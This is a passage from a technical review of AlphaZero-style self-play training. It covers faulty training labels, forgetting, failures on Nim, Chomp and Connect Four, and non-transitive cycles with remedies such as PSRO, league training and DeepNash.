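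At the worst stage, 27–32% of games reached the limit. These were the longest games and contributed the most positions, so 36–38% of the positions entering the training data carried labels from them. The labels also applied to the openings and middlegames of those games, so a weakness in endings affected how the network judged earlier positions. Removing the old data would not necessarily have undone the harm, because the network had already learned from it and was producing new games based on what it had learned.

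To fix this, Braun ran a full search on the last position of every game that reached the limit and used the resulting value as the label. Long endings got full searches again and returned to the training data. Afterwards the program could again win from winning positions. However, the length limit, the resignation rules and several other settings had changed at about the same time, so the effect of each change is unknown.

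A separate test supports the new labels. Braun let games continue past the limit to see how they ended, and compared ways of predicting the result by their Brier score, which measures the squared error of predicted probabilities, so lower is better. A full search scored 0.444, and a count of the remaining pieces scored 0.491. With a later network, the search scored 0.193 and the count 0.388. Braun gives no score for the shallow searches that had produced the faulty labels, so the test doesn't show how much better the new labels were.

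Labels can mislead in Go as well. Jang reports in *AutoGo*, the code page for the 2026 AlphaGo rebuild, that the best model plays reasonably well but doesn't properly distinguish live groups from dead ones, and attributes this to training under the Tromp-Taylor rules. Under these rules, if both sides pass before anyone has captured a dead group, its owner gets points for it and may win a game that human players would score as a loss. Much stronger programs have trained under the same rules, so the rules can't be the whole explanation.

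### When most games end the same way

Playing out a game teaches the value network very little if the result is almost certain in advance. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, host Dwarkesh Patel makes this argument about language models that learn from right-or-wrong feedback, and the arithmetic also applies to games. When two sides are evenly matched and there are no draws, each result provides one bit of information. If one side wins 95% of games, the average drops to 0.29 bits. At 99%, it is 0.08 bits, so the program would need about twelve games to learn as much as it would from one even game.

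The policy network suffers too, because the search needs differences in value between the moves. Take two moves with priors of 0.5 each and an 800-visit search with *c* = 1.1:

| Difference in value | Visits to the better move |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 91% |
| 0.02 | 62% |
| 0.002 | 51% |

A side's moves all have values close to −1 when it is losing almost every game, and close to 0 when nearly every game is drawn. In both cases the differences between moves are so small that an error of a few hundredths in the value network can outweigh them. The visit shares then reflect the priors and the network's errors.

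Braun considered tuning the chess program's settings on 7×7 and 9×9 Go, which would have taken less compute, but gave up the idea because the best settings for these games seemed unlikely to suit chess. The first player had a strong advantage, games were short, and the value network quickly learned to predict the results. About half of the chess program's self-play games start from positions in earlier ones. The program picks only positions with values between −0.8 and 0.8 and two or three plausible moves, so it doesn't restart games that are already decided.

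In the Tablut run, the program's results as attacker and defender diverged late in training. Up to iteration 75 of 100, it won roughly 70–80% of its games against earlier versions of itself on either side. After that, its win rate rose to 86% as attacker and fell to 52% as defender. The average of the two changed much less, so a single rating would have hidden most of the divergence. By the end, when the latest version played itself, the attacker was winning about 65% of games.

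Lees and Matiisen suggest that their version of the rules may favour the attacker or that defending may be harder to learn, but they didn't test which is right. Uninformative results are unlikely to be the cause, because the result of a game that one side wins 65% of the time still provides 0.93 bits of information, out of a maximum of 1. Part of the defender's decline may also have come from facing better attackers as the pool of earlier versions improved during training, so it could have won fewer games without playing any worse.

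### Forgetting

The network uses the same weights to evaluate every position, so training on one kind of position can change how it evaluates another. Normally the training data include both kinds, which keeps the network accurate on each. But AlphaGo Zero's window of recent games turned over completely every 20 cycles. If the program learned to avoid a bad opening, examples of that opening would soon disappear from its data, while each update continued to change the weights it used to evaluate such positions.

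When Lees and Matiisen's Tablut program began to do worse against its own earlier versions, they doubled the training window from 8 to 16 iterations, about 4.2 million positions, and randomly rotated the board in the training examples. In a further run, they also had the program play a quarter of its games against earlier versions. The final rating rose with each step and reached 1,235 points above random play. They introduced the larger window and the rotations together, so the effects of those two changes can't be separated.

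A larger window also keeps old games in which the program played badly. Braun therefore began with room for 600,000 positions, so that new games quickly replaced the weakest ones, and gradually increased the limit to 20 million. Even so, when the final network was selected, the window held 16 million of the 209 million positions that the run had produced, and the other 92% had been discarded.

Forgetting can also make the search choose worse moves than the policy network would on its own. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Jang describes a program that plays well but resigns most of its games. Final positions disappear from its training data, and the value network stops evaluating them accurately. The search then carries these wrong values up the tree and chooses worse moves as a result. Since the policy network trains on the search's choices, it gets worse too. Jang presents this as an illustration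 and gives no measurements. The suggested remedy is to play 10% of games to the end, much like the chess program's games without resignation.

A program can also reuse old positions by searching them again with the current network and training on the new results. Jang found that this made training more stable, provided that the program could still reach those positions in its own games. Otherwise the network used capacity on positions it would never reach. Braun built such a system for an earlier design but didn't keep it, and never measured whether it was a better use of computing than playing new games.

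### Where the chess run levelled off

Braun's program stopped improving, and the evidence doesn't point to a single cause. Over 9.2 hours of further training, its average rating in quick tests at 64 visits per move was 3 points higher in the second half than in the first. In more thorough tests of three networks from late in training, the rating rose by 16 points from the first network to the last at 64 visits per move, but fell by 52 at 400 visits. Each figure comes from 100 games and is uncertain by around 50 points, so neither change is strong evidence that the program got better or worse.

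Braun expects that more of the same training might add tens of points but not hundreds. The proposed next steps are a larger network, more search during self-play, a larger training window, and fewer repetitions of each position in training. More search would help if the targets are too close to the priors, and a larger window would help if the network is forgetting. One attempt has already been made with a larger network, which started out reproducing the smaller network's predictions and then matched its strength, but didn't clearly exceed it. That attempt was short, so it doesn't rule out network size as the limit.

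Earlier runs had two faults unrelated to the games. In one, the software that converts the network for fast play changed the network's move probabilities without reporting an error, so the network that played differed from the one in training. In the other, the program switched to a larger network because its training loss was lower. The larger network had trained longer on the same games and fitted them better, but it was about 270 Elo points weaker. Braun now compares the two forms of the network after every conversion and uses match results to decide when to switch networks.

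Jang recommends alternating between playing and training at first, because problems are easier to trace than when both run at once. Jang had the AI model Claude run the loop one step at a time and comment whenever an iteration looked unstable, which caught failing runs early.

### Language models that train on their own tasks

Self-play for language models can stall within a few rounds. *R-Diverse* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) examines R-Zero, a method in which one copy of a model writes questions and another learns to answer them, treating its own most common answer as correct. With a model of 4 billion parameters, the average score on seven mathematics tests rose from 42.6 to 49.1 after three rounds, then fell to 42.9 by the fifth. Li and colleagues blame the questions, which looked varied but increasingly required the same reasoning as earlier ones. The share that another language model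 judged to be repeats rose from 71% to 84%. Their own method, also called R-Diverse, penalises questions that resemble earlier ones and mixes old questions into the training data. It was still improving after five rounds, when it scored 52.6. Without the old questions it reached only 51.2, which they take as a sign of forgetting. Training on the most common answer could also reinforce the model's own errors, as shared mistakes do in games, but the experiments don't isolate that effect. SPIRAL, which trains language models by having them play zero-sum games against themselves, scored 47.0 in the same comparison, but one score isn't enough to tell when its improvement levels off.

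## Why does self-play fail to master Nim, Chomp and Connect Four?

Computers can work out the best moves in any position of Nim, Connect Four, or Chomp on a medium-sized board, so researchers can check a trained program move by move instead of relying on its rating. In recent experiments, AlphaZero-style programs made elementary mistakes in all three games. Perhaps their networks couldn't represent the rule for correct play, the training labels were too unreliable to learn it from, or the training runs were too short.

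### Who is winning at Nim?

Nim starts with several heaps of counters. Players take turns removing one or more counters from a single heap, and whoever takes the last counter wins. Nim is an impartial game, meaning both players have the same moves available in every position.

A short calculation shows who is winning. Write each heap's size in binary and add the numbers without carrying, so that a column gives 0 if it contains an even number of ones and 1 if it contains an odd number. The result is called the nim-sum. The player to move is losing if the nim-sum is zero and winning otherwise. For heaps of 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3, the calculation looks like this:

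| Heap | Fours | Twos | Ones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Nim-sum | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Every column contains two ones, so the player to move is losing. Any move changes one heap, which leaves at least one column with an odd number of ones. The opponent can then make every column even again by choosing a heap with a one in the leftmost odd column and flipping its digits in all the odd columns.

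Suppose the player takes one counter from the last heap. The heaps are now 1, 2, 4, 4 and 2, the nim-sum is 1, and the player to move is winning. Taking the heap of 1 is the only one of the 13 legal moves that wins. A difference of one counter determines whether the player to move is winning, and the same would be true with fifty heaps.

In Nim, you can't tell who is winning from only part of the board. Suppose the heaps started with 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, and the last one is now hidden and could hold anything from 0 to 9. Whatever the other four heaps contain, exactly one of those ten sizes makes the nim-sum zero. If all ten are equally likely, the visible heaps give no information about who is winning. In Go or chess, half the board usually gives some idea of who is ahead. Zhou and Riis (2022) argue in *Impartial Games* that this difference makes Nim so hard for self-play, because there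 are no partial patterns from which a network could learn a rough evaluation and then refine it.

### Champions and experts

Zhou and Riis (final version in *Machine Learning*, 2026) distinguish two levels of mastery. A champion gets the best possible result against any opponent from the normal starting position, while an expert finds the best move in every position that can legally arise.

A champion at a game can be far from an expert. For example, in Nim with one heap of 2 and 100 heaps of 1, the first player wins by taking both counters from the heap of 2. Every later move removes one counter, so the first player gets the last one no matter what either side does. A program can therefore become a champion at this game by memorising one move. An expert also has to handle positions in which some heaps of 1 are gone and the heap of 2 is still there, by taking both counters from the heap of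 2 if the number of heaps of 1 is even, and one counter if it is odd.

A program can keep gaining rating against its earlier versions while remaining far from expert, because their games may never reach the positions it would misplay.

### From five heaps to seven

In their main experiment, Zhou and Riis trained programs on boards with five heaps of 1, 3, 5, 7 and 9 counters, then added a sixth heap of 11 and a seventh of 13. The network was an LSTM, which reads its input one symbol at a time and keeps a memory of what it has read. Each counter was one symbol. They chose an LSTM because it can, in principle, track whether a long string contains an odd or even number of ones. The program made 50 visits per move with five heaps, 60 with six and 100 with seven.

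The program's rating rose quickly with five heaps and more slowly with six. With seven, it stalled after about 420 iterations. By then the policy network's favourite move was hardly more likely to be correct than a random one, and the value network did no better than a coin toss at telling won positions from lost ones:

| Heaps | Possible positions | Value network correct | Always answering "won" |
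|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3,840 | about 90% | 90% |
| 6 | 46,080 | just over 60% | 92.5% |
| 7 | 645,120 | about 50% | 93.6% |

The last column follows from the nim-sum and makes even the five-heap result look less impressive. Exactly one in ten of the five-heap positions is lost for the player to move, so a network could score 90% by always answering "won". The trained network's overall accuracy therefore doesn't show that it had learned the rule, although it had learned something, since it correctly judged that the best first move leaves the opponent in a lost position. For the larger boards, Zhou and Riis tested 10,000 random positions. If these were spread evenly over the possible positions, both networks did much worse than they would have by always answering "won".

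Self-play can produce such poor results because every game has a winner and a loser, so about half of the positions in a game are labeled "lost". On the seven-heap board, only about one in sixteen positions is really lost for the player to move. If early games visited the possible positions evenly, more than 40% of the labels would be wrong.

More search didn't always help. With heaps of 1, 3, 5, 5 and 9, the only winning move is to take seven counters from the heap of nine. The policy network assigned a prior of 97.4% to taking eight instead. The value network correctly rated that move as losing, but the search still didn't find the winning one. According to the published visit shares, the winning move got one of the first 65,536 visits and about nine of the first 4.2 million.

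In a six-heap position, the policy network also gave its highest prior to a losing move, but that prior was only 47.4%. This time the search found the winning move, which had 54% of the visits after 65,536 but only three of the first 1,024. The program trained with 60 visits per move, so its training target would not have reflected the later shift to the winning move.

Zhou and Riis tested whether the network was at fault by replacing it with two lookup tables on the five-heap board. The tables stored a separate policy and value for every position, so what the program learned about one position couldn't affect another. The tables eventually reached about 80% accuracy. The policy table was about twice as accurate as the policy network, so the network caused part of the problem, but the value table was no more accurate than the value network. Because a table can store any answer exactly, the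 remaining errors must come from wrong targets or from positions that the program rarely visited.

In a second test, each player could take counters only from certain heaps. The best strategy is then to take one counter at a time, to avoid running out first. The program learned this within ten iterations, which makes a basic fault in the software unlikely. But the result doesn't establish that parity caused the failure on Nim, because a game in which the same kind of move is always right is easier than Nim in other ways too.

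### Parity in chess

Some chess endgames also depend on parity, because the player who runs out of harmless moves first has to make a damaging one. Zhou and Riis constructed a position in which the pawn moves work like a small game of Nim, and tested an older Leela Chess Zero network on it. The policy network gave a losing pawn move a prior probability of 50.4% and the winning one 20.7%. But the value network gave the winning move a 90% chance of success, and the search switched to it within a few visits.

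They also describe a position from a game against Stockfish in which Leela had a forced checkmate in five moves. The first move had the second-highest prior, 16.5%, but Leela didn't find the mate in more than a million visits. A conventional chess program, which checks forcing lines more systematically, would normally find it almost at once. Leela's search was poorly guided here, but parity isn't obviously the cause, so the example doesn't show that Nim's particular difficulty is common in chess. Queen Mary University of London, where Riis works, says in its summary of the research that the results don't diminish what self-play has achieved in chess and Go.

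### Can a network learn odd and even?

Riis (2024), in *Mastering NIM and Impartial Games with Weak Neural Networks*, proves that some networks can't play perfect Nim. The proof covers networks whose number of layers and set of possible weight values stay the same as the board grows. Fixed-depth circuits of AND, OR and NOT gates can reproduce any such network. By a classic theorem, these circuits need an impractically large number of gates to tell whether a long string contains an odd number of ones.

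The proof then uses a board with one heap of 2 and many single counters. The winning move there depends on whether the number of single counters is odd or even, so a network that always found it would be computing parity, which the theorem rules out.

The theorem doesn't explain the failure on seven heaps, because it applies to boards of growing size, and a large enough network could memorise any single board. It also doesn't cover networks that take more steps for longer inputs, such as an LSTM, which can compute parity by keeping one bit in memory and flipping it at every counter.

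Training may not find this solution. *Exploring Parity Challenges in Reinforcement Learning through Curriculum Learning with Noisy Labels* (Zhou and Riis, 2023) left out the game and trained LSTMs to detect whether a string contained an odd number of ones. A network with only 16 units learned this perfectly for random strings of 20 symbols. The paper also cites an experiment in which an LSTM failed to learn from 100,000 random strings of length 50, but succeeded when the lengths varied from 1 to 50. The rule was the same in both cases, so the network was able to represent it but needed easier examples to learn it.

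Parity is hard to learn from long random strings because the weight updates are nearly the same whichever symbols the rule counts. The differences between the updates shrink exponentially as the strings get longer, so the updates carry almost no information about which rule produced the labels.

Zhou and Riis then added wrong labels to a mixture of easy and hard strings. They lowered the share of wrong labels as the network became more accurate, to imitate a self-play program whose results become more reliable. With strings of 20 symbols, the network still learned parity when 45% of the labels were wrong at the start, but with 100 symbols, a share above 5% could prevent it from learning.

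A seven-heap Nim board takes 55 symbols, including the separators between heaps, so it falls between these two cases. Nim is also harder than the exercise because the network has to compute several parities and turn them into a move. The exercise was easier in another way, because its labels improved whenever the network did, while in self-play they improve only if a better network also leads to better moves.

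Networks can also fail at Nim when their training labels are correct. Riis generated a million positions with 20 heaps of up to 15 counters, labelled every winning move correctly, and trained an ordinary network with two hidden layers on 80% of the positions. After 200 passes through the data, it chose a winning move in about 8% of test positions, close to what random play would achieve. The theorem doesn't cover some of this network's features, such as layers that rescale their inputs, so training may have failed to find the rule even if some setting of the weights would have worked.

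### Adding the previous position

The same kind of network learned to win when Riis gave it the previous position as well as the current one. In Nim, the previous position doesn't affect which moves are good, but it can make them easier to find. Take the heaps 1, 2, 4, 4 and 3 again, with a nim-sum of zero. The opponent takes one counter from the last heap, which goes from 011 to 010 in binary. Only the ones column has changed, so the winning reply must change only that column, which taking the heap of 1 does. The network only has to compare the heap that changed with its earlier size, instead of computing the nim-sum of all the heaps.

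With both positions as input, the network's accuracy on test positions was 54% after 23 passes through the data, 99% after 67 and practically 100% after 178. According to Riis, it stayed near 54% for a while because the last digit of the nim-sum happened to be 1 in about 54% of the positions. The network could reach that accuracy by learning the other digits and always predicting 1 for the last.

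The method only works for a player who is already winning. In all of Riis's examples, the previous position had a nim-sum of zero, so the correct reply was always to undo the opponent's change. If the previous nim-sum wasn't zero, undoing the change doesn't make it zero. This may be why the advantage was smaller in real games, most of which started from a nonzero nim-sum. Networks that received both positions won about 60% of games against those that received one, or 80% when both sides searched with 200 visits per move. These networks also learned from positions with correct answers, and Riis doesn't claim that self-play would have taught them the same.

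### Chomp and Connect Four

Players of Chomp take turns choosing a square on a rectangular grid and removing it together with everything below it and to its right. Whoever has to take the poisoned square in the top left corner loses. Chomp, like Nim, is an impartial game, so each position behaves like a single Nim heap of a certain size, called its Grundy number. The player to move is losing if this number is zero. A solver works backwards from the end of the game, giving each position the smallest whole number not already given to a position reachable from it in one move.

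In Connect Four, players take turns dropping discs into a grid seven columns wide and six rows high, and the first to get four in a row wins. The game isn't impartial, because each player uses a different colour. An exact solver can score every move in every position.

Kong, Ram and Yu (2026) trained AlphaZero-style programs on both games in *AlphaZero in Sparsely Rewarded Games*. On a square Chomp board, the first player can win easily by taking the square diagonally next to the poisoned one, which leaves only one row and one column. These work like two equal Nim heaps, so the player can then copy each of the opponent's moves in the other heap. In the self-play games that Kong and colleagues show for 9×9 and 10×10 boards, the program followed this strategy without mistakes.

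In Chomp on a 10×11 board, the only winning first move is the third square of the third row, and no symmetry helps with the rest of the game. Kong and colleagues had each program play 60 games against itself on this board, 60 on a 9×10 board and 60 in Connect Four. The standard program made at least one error in every game. It got the first move wrong in all 120 games of Chomp, so it fell short even of a champion's standard.

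They then added labels from the exact solvers. While training, the network received an extra penalty for giving low probabilities to the best moves:

$$L = L_{\text{policy}} + L_{\text{value}} - \lambda \sum_a q_a \log p_a$$

*p* is the policy network's set of probabilities, and *q* divides nearly all the probability equally among the solver's best moves. The constant λ sets the weight of the penalty. The program searched as before and still trained its value network on the results of its own games.

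| Game and version | Games without error | Best moves in these games | Best moves in random positions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chomp 9×10, standard | 0 of 60 | 61% | 17 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, with past positions | 0 of 60 | 48% | 6 of 34 |
| Chomp 9×10, with solver labels | 34 of 60 | 95% | 34 of 34 |
| Chomp 10×11, standard | 0 of 60 | 47% | 14 of 35 |
| Chomp 10×11, with past positions | 0 of 60 | 46% | 10 of 35 |
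| Chomp 10×11, with solver labels | 60 of 60 | 100% | 29 of 35 |
| Connect Four, standard | 0 of 60 | 79% | 33 of 56 |
| Connect Four, with solver labels | 0 of 60 | 85% | 43 of 56 |

The percentages leave out lost Chomp positions, because no move there is better than another. With solver labels, the first player on the 10×11 board made the best move all 793 times. The second player never got a winning position, so these games don't test how well the program would play from one. In positions reached by random moves, the program missed the best move in 6 of 35, so it wasn't an expert, although it played like a champion against its own replies.

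Kong and colleagues tested Riis's proposal on Chomp by giving the network three recent positions instead of one. This didn't help on either board and made play clearly worse on the 9×10 one. They don't regard this as evidence against the proposal for Nim, which they didn't test. A Nim move changes one heap, and comparing its old and new sizes shows how the nim-sum has changed. A Chomp move can remove a large block of squares, and no similar comparison gives the change in the Grundy number. So the idea depends on knowing which feature of a move matters.

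### What the solver labels say about the causes

The network in the solver-label runs was built the same way as the standard one, so the standard program's failure in Chomp can't be due to a network that was unable to represent the right moves in the positions it usually met. The network trained on solver labels may still not have represented a general rule. All training games started from the same position, so it could have memorised many of the lines that followed, which would fit its errors in random positions on the 10×11 board. Memorisation would also explain why correct labels were enough in Chomp but not for Riis's single-position network, which faced random positions on a 20-heap board.

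The results better fit the explanation that faulty labels caused the failure. However, the solver directly corrected only the policy labels. It affected the value labels indirectly, because better moves lead to results that better reflect who was winning.

Kong and colleagues report that the standard program won from only 3% of theoretically lost positions on the 9×10 board and 4% on the 10×11 board. But it also lost from winning positions. In each game, the eventual loser was to move in about half of the positions, so the published totals imply that roughly 16% of all positions on the 9×10 board, and 22% on the 10×11 board, ended with the wrong result. These figures come from test games with the finished networks, and the training games probably contained more errors.

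With solver labels, the share of wrong results on the 10×11 board fell to zero. On the 9×10 board it stayed at about 16%, even though the program now found the best move 95% of the time, because one late mistake mislabels all the earlier positions. The policy network evidently learned good moves despite these errors, so better policy labels probably mattered most. The experiment can't show whether the original policy labels did harm because they favored wrong moves or because they mostly repeated what the network already predicted.

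The standard runs may also have been too short. In Chomp, each run had 10 iterations of 700 games, with 800 visits per move, and Kong and colleagues repeated it three times from different random starts. These 7,000 games are fewer than a third of what AlphaGo Zero played in one training cycle. The solver-label runs had the same number of games, so 7,000 were enough when the policy network had correct moves to learn from. Without the solver's labels, a program might need many more, but Kong and colleagues didn't continue the standard runs to find out. They also didn't vary the amount of search or the size of the network, and they say their results support weak training signals as an explanation but don't isolate them as the cause.

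Zhou and Riis ran many more iterations for Nim, but each had only 100 games, so the seven-heap program had played only about 42,000 games when its rating stalled. They didn't try Gumbel variants of the search or a wide range of network designs, and they don't claim to have proved that AlphaZero can't learn Nim. But the network's guesses were still close to random when the rating stalled, and the games it was producing gave it little to learn from, so more games of the same kind would probably have helped less than in Chomp.

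A longer run seems most likely to help in Connect Four, which would fit the steady gains Neumann and Gros found there from larger networks and more computing. The Connect Four programs played 14,000 training games, and even the standard one found the best move 79% of the time. Solver labels delayed the first mistake from about the second move to about the sixth, but every game still contained a mistake.

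## When does self-play go in circles, and do varied opponents help?

A program can fail to progress through self-play, even if it searches well and learns from correct results, because each new version beats the previous one but loses to an older one. This can happen when strategies are non-transitive, as in rock-paper-scissors. Most proposed remedies train the program against a wider range of opponents, although some recent programs have become superhuman by playing only against their current version.

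### Chasing the latest version

If a rock-paper-scissors program always trains a best response to its latest version, rock leads to paper, paper to scissors and scissors back to rock, so version 301 is identical to version 1. More training games wouldn't help, because each version is already the best possible reply to the opponent it trained against.

In fictitious play, the program looks for a best response to the average of all its past versions. The table starts from a single version that plays rock. A win counts as 1 and a loss as −1. If two signs score equally well, the program plays the one it has played less often.

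| Past rock, paper, scissors | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Next version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | Paper |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | Paper |
| 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1/5 | 1/5 | Scissors |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | Rock |

From here on the program plays three rocks, three papers, three scissors and so on. The versions still cycle, but each new one changes the average less. After 300 versions the program has played rock 100 times, paper 101 times and scissors 99 times, and a best response to this mixture gains only 1/300 of a point per game.

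The latest version on its own is no less exploitable than before. To benefit from fictitious play, the program has to play the average of its strategies over training, so it must either store its old versions or train another network to imitate their mixture.

### Splitting a game into skill and cycles

Balduzzi, Garnelo and colleagues (2019), in *Open-ended Learning in Symmetric Zero-sum Games*, prove that any two-player zero-sum game between programs splits into a transitive part and a cyclic part. If φ(*v*, *w*) is the expected score of program *v* against program *w*, then

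$$\phi(v, w) = \big[f(v) - f(w)\big] + c(v, w)$$

where *f*(*v*) is the average score of *v* against all programs in the pool. The first part works like a rating, since it depends only on the difference between two numbers. The remainder *c* averages zero for every program, so anything a program gains from it against some opponents it loses against others.

For example, suppose A scores 0.7 against B, B scores 0.7 against C, and C scores 0.1 against A. If a game against oneself counts as 0, the averages are 0.2 for A, 0 for B and −0.2 for C. Subtracting C's average from A's gives a predicted score of 0.4 for A against C, but A scores −0.1. The cyclic part accounts for this difference of 0.5. It also accounts for the difference between A's score of 0.7 against B and the predicted 0.2.

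The split depends on which programs are in the pool. Without B, C would just appear slightly stronger than A. Similarly, a pool of closely related networks can look almost perfectly transitive until an unrelated program is added.

Training against an equally strong copy is enough in a purely transitive game, where anything that helps against one opponent helps against all of them. In a cyclic game, getting better against one opponent means getting worse against others, and self-play cannot reveal those losses.

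### Are games most cyclic at middling skill?

Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020), in *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, argue that the games people enjoy have few ways to play almost perfectly, few ways to lose to everybody, and many styles in between that beat one another in cycles. If height stands for skill and width for the number of these styles, each game looks like a spinning top.

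"Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops" proves that Go contains a cycle of at least 2^1000 strategies, in which each strategy beats the next and the last beats the first. In the proof, each player first identifies itself by the order in which it fills its own half of the board, which can encode about 1,000 bits. The player that is supposed to lose that matchup then resigns. Nobody plays Go like this, so the proof doesn't show that training runs into such cycles.

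The evidence for the shape comes from experiments on small games, including Connect Four, noughts and crosses, and Go on 3×3 and 4×4 boards. Czarnecki and colleagues created about 1,000 programs per game by varying search depth and random choices, and included some that tried to lose. They computed an equilibrium mixture of all the programs, set aside the programs in that mixture as the top group, and repeated the process with the rest. The groups of middling skill were the largest. *JiangJun* (2023) reports a similar pattern in more than 10,000 games of xiangqi (Chinese chess) from an online platform.

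Blotto does not have this shape. Each player secretly divides a fixed number of units among several fields and wins the fields where they have more units than the opponent. The groups kept growing towards the top, because a strong player has to mix more and more allocations to stay unpredictable.

Czarnecki and colleagues also tested a simple learner that kept a pool of programs and repeatedly replaced the oldest with one that beat the pool on average. With a small pool, the learner went in circles. In most of the games people play, it reached the strongest programs once the pool exceeded a certain size, but nobody knows that size in advance for a full-sized game.

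### What the Go adversary refutes

The opponent trained to beat KataGo loses to amateurs, and amateurs lose to KataGo, so the three form a cycle that includes both amateur and superhuman players. In the simplest version of the spinning-top model, strategies are grouped into layers by skill, and each strategy beats all those in lower layers. All three players would then have to share one layer, which makes it hard to argue that superhuman programs are in the narrow upper part of the spinning top, where style hardly matters.

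The example is consistent with the claim that cycles disappear close to perfect play, because no opponent can beat perfect play and KataGo was evidently far from it. It also fits a looser version of the model, in which a stronger group only has to avoid losing overall to a weaker one. But the small-board experiments could easily have missed cycles of this kind, because they sampled general-purpose search programs, none trained to beat a particular opponent. Czarnecki and colleagues themselves warn that cycles may be a bigger problem for learning programs than for people, and mention the weaknesses that human players found in OpenAI Five, a program for the video game Dota 2.

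Perfect play in Go doesn't require choosing moves at random, as it does in rock-paper-scissors. So when Go programs beat each other in a cycle, every program in it makes mistakes that better training could in principle correct.

### Pools of past versions and PSRO

The simplest remedy is to save a version of the program every so often and draw some of its training opponents from these saved versions. OpenAI Five trained against both its saved versions and its current one. Saved versions take little storage, but each game against one replaces a game against the current version. If the program could always find an exact best response to an equal mixture of all past versions, this would be fictitious play, with its guarantee of convergence.

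With a pool of past versions as opponents, the new version has to beat the old ones, whereas a larger training window only keeps old games in the data.

Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017), in *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, introduced policy-space response oracles (PSRO), which choose the mixture of opponents more carefully:

1. Start with one policy, usually random play.
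2. Let all policies in the pool play each other and record the average results in a table.
3. Compute a mixture of policies from the table, for example its Nash equilibrium.
4. Train a new policy against opponents drawn from this mixture, add it to the pool and return to step 2.

In rock-paper-scissors, if PSRO starts with only rock in its pool, it adds paper, the best response. The equilibrium between rock and paper is to play only paper, so PSRO adds scissors next. With all three in the pool, the equilibrium is to play each one third of the time, and no new policy can beat that mixture. PSRO solves the game with three policies, whereas the average policy in fictitious play only approaches that mixture.

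The method is guaranteed to reach an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games if it uses exact best responses and equilibrium mixtures, but in the worst case it must first add every strategy in the game. Each new policy also needs its own training run, in which it often relearns the same basic skills, and it must play the rest of the pool to fill in the payoff table. Researchers are still trying to reduce the number of games this takes, for example in *Sample-Efficient Policy Space Response Oracles with Joint Experience Best Response* (2026).

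Lanctot and colleagues tested PSRO and a faster parallel variant on Leduc poker, a six-card game small enough for exploitability to be measured. Both improved faster at first than neural fictitious self-play, in which a network learns to imitate the average of past best responses. But both then levelled off, and neural fictitious self-play ended up less exploitable. PSRO and its variant did better against fixed, weaker opponents, so the choice of method depends on whether the aim is to be hard to exploit or to punish opponents' mistakes.

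Lanctot and colleagues trained programs together in a laser-tag game, then paired them with programs from another run. The programs scored 34% less with these new opponents on a small map and 72% less on a larger one, because plain training had made them depend on the habits of one particular opponent. With the parallel variant, the losses were only 5.5% and 15%.

Balduzzi and colleagues compared ways of choosing opponents in Blotto, with ten coins and three fields. Their own method encourages specialists by training each useful program only against those it already beats or ties. It did best for the same number of training steps. The two ordinary versions of PSRO, one with an equilibrium mixture and the other with an equal mixture, did about as well as each other. Self-play did worst when they counted only its final program, but slightly outperformed both ordinary versions of PSRO when they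 counted all its programs. Much of the benefit in Blotto apparently came from keeping the old programs, whichever opponents they had trained against.

### The AlphaStar league

AlphaStar, DeepMind's program for the video game StarCraft II, reached Grandmaster level in 2019. It trained in a league of programs. *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes the league as containing main agents, main exploiters and league exploiters. Main agents train to be strong against all opponents, main exploiters train to beat the main agents, and league exploiters train to find weaknesses across the whole league. An exploiter doesn't have to play well in general. If it keeps winning with one trick, the main agents lose games until they learn to counter it.

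Czarnecki and colleagues give a theoretical reason for using exploiters. If a pool contains every member of one of their equilibrium groups, any program that beats the entire pool must belong to a stronger group. Exploiters are meant to add the styles the pool is missing. But nobody can check whether a StarCraft league contains a complete group, so the theorem doesn't guarantee that a program trained in that league improves.

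League training requires many programs to train at once. The final league analysed by Czarnecki and colleagues contained 900 agents. Its results also had the spinning-top shape, though the researchers caution that this partly reflects how the agents had trained. AlphaStar also learned from expert human games, so we can't tell from its rank how much the exploiters contributed.

### Changing the learning rule instead

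In Stratego, two players secretly arrange 40 pieces each, and a piece's rank usually stays hidden until it fights. A predictable player is easy to exploit, so good play requires bluffing. Perolat, de Vylder and colleagues (2022), in *Mastering the Game of Stratego with Model-Free Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, considered methods such as PSRO too slow and memory-hungry for a game this large. Their program, DeepNash, trains only by self-play and avoids cycles by changing the reward:

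$$r'_i = r_i - \eta \log\frac{\pi_i(a_i)}{\pi_i^{\text{ref}}(a_i)} + \eta \log\frac{\pi_j(a_j)}{\pi_j^{\text{ref}}(a_j)}$$

Here π is a player's current policy, π^ref is a fixed reference policy, *j* is the opponent of player *i*, and η sets the strength of the change. A player receives a penalty for choosing a move more often than the reference policy does, and a bonus when the opponent does so. Both players learn in this modified game until their policies stop changing. These policies become the new reference, and the procedure repeats.

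Perolat and colleagues illustrate this with matching pennies. Two players each show heads or tails, and one wins if the coins match, while the other wins if they differ. At equilibrium both players show heads 50% of the time, but ordinary learning tends to circle around that point. With η = 0.2 and reference policies of 99.9% heads, the policies settle at 89.6% heads for one player and 26.3% for the other. Continuing the calculation gives about 47% and 39% in the next round, and 48% and 50% in the round after that.

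These resting points provably approach an equilibrium when the updates are exact. For DeepNash, a neural network that plays Stratego, the evidence is only empirical, and nobody can compute a best response to measure its exploitability. DeepNash won 42 of 50 ranked online games against human experts and placed third on the site. It also won at least 97% of its games against each of eight older programs, none of which were used in its training. Training took up to 7.2 million updates, each on a batch of 768 games.

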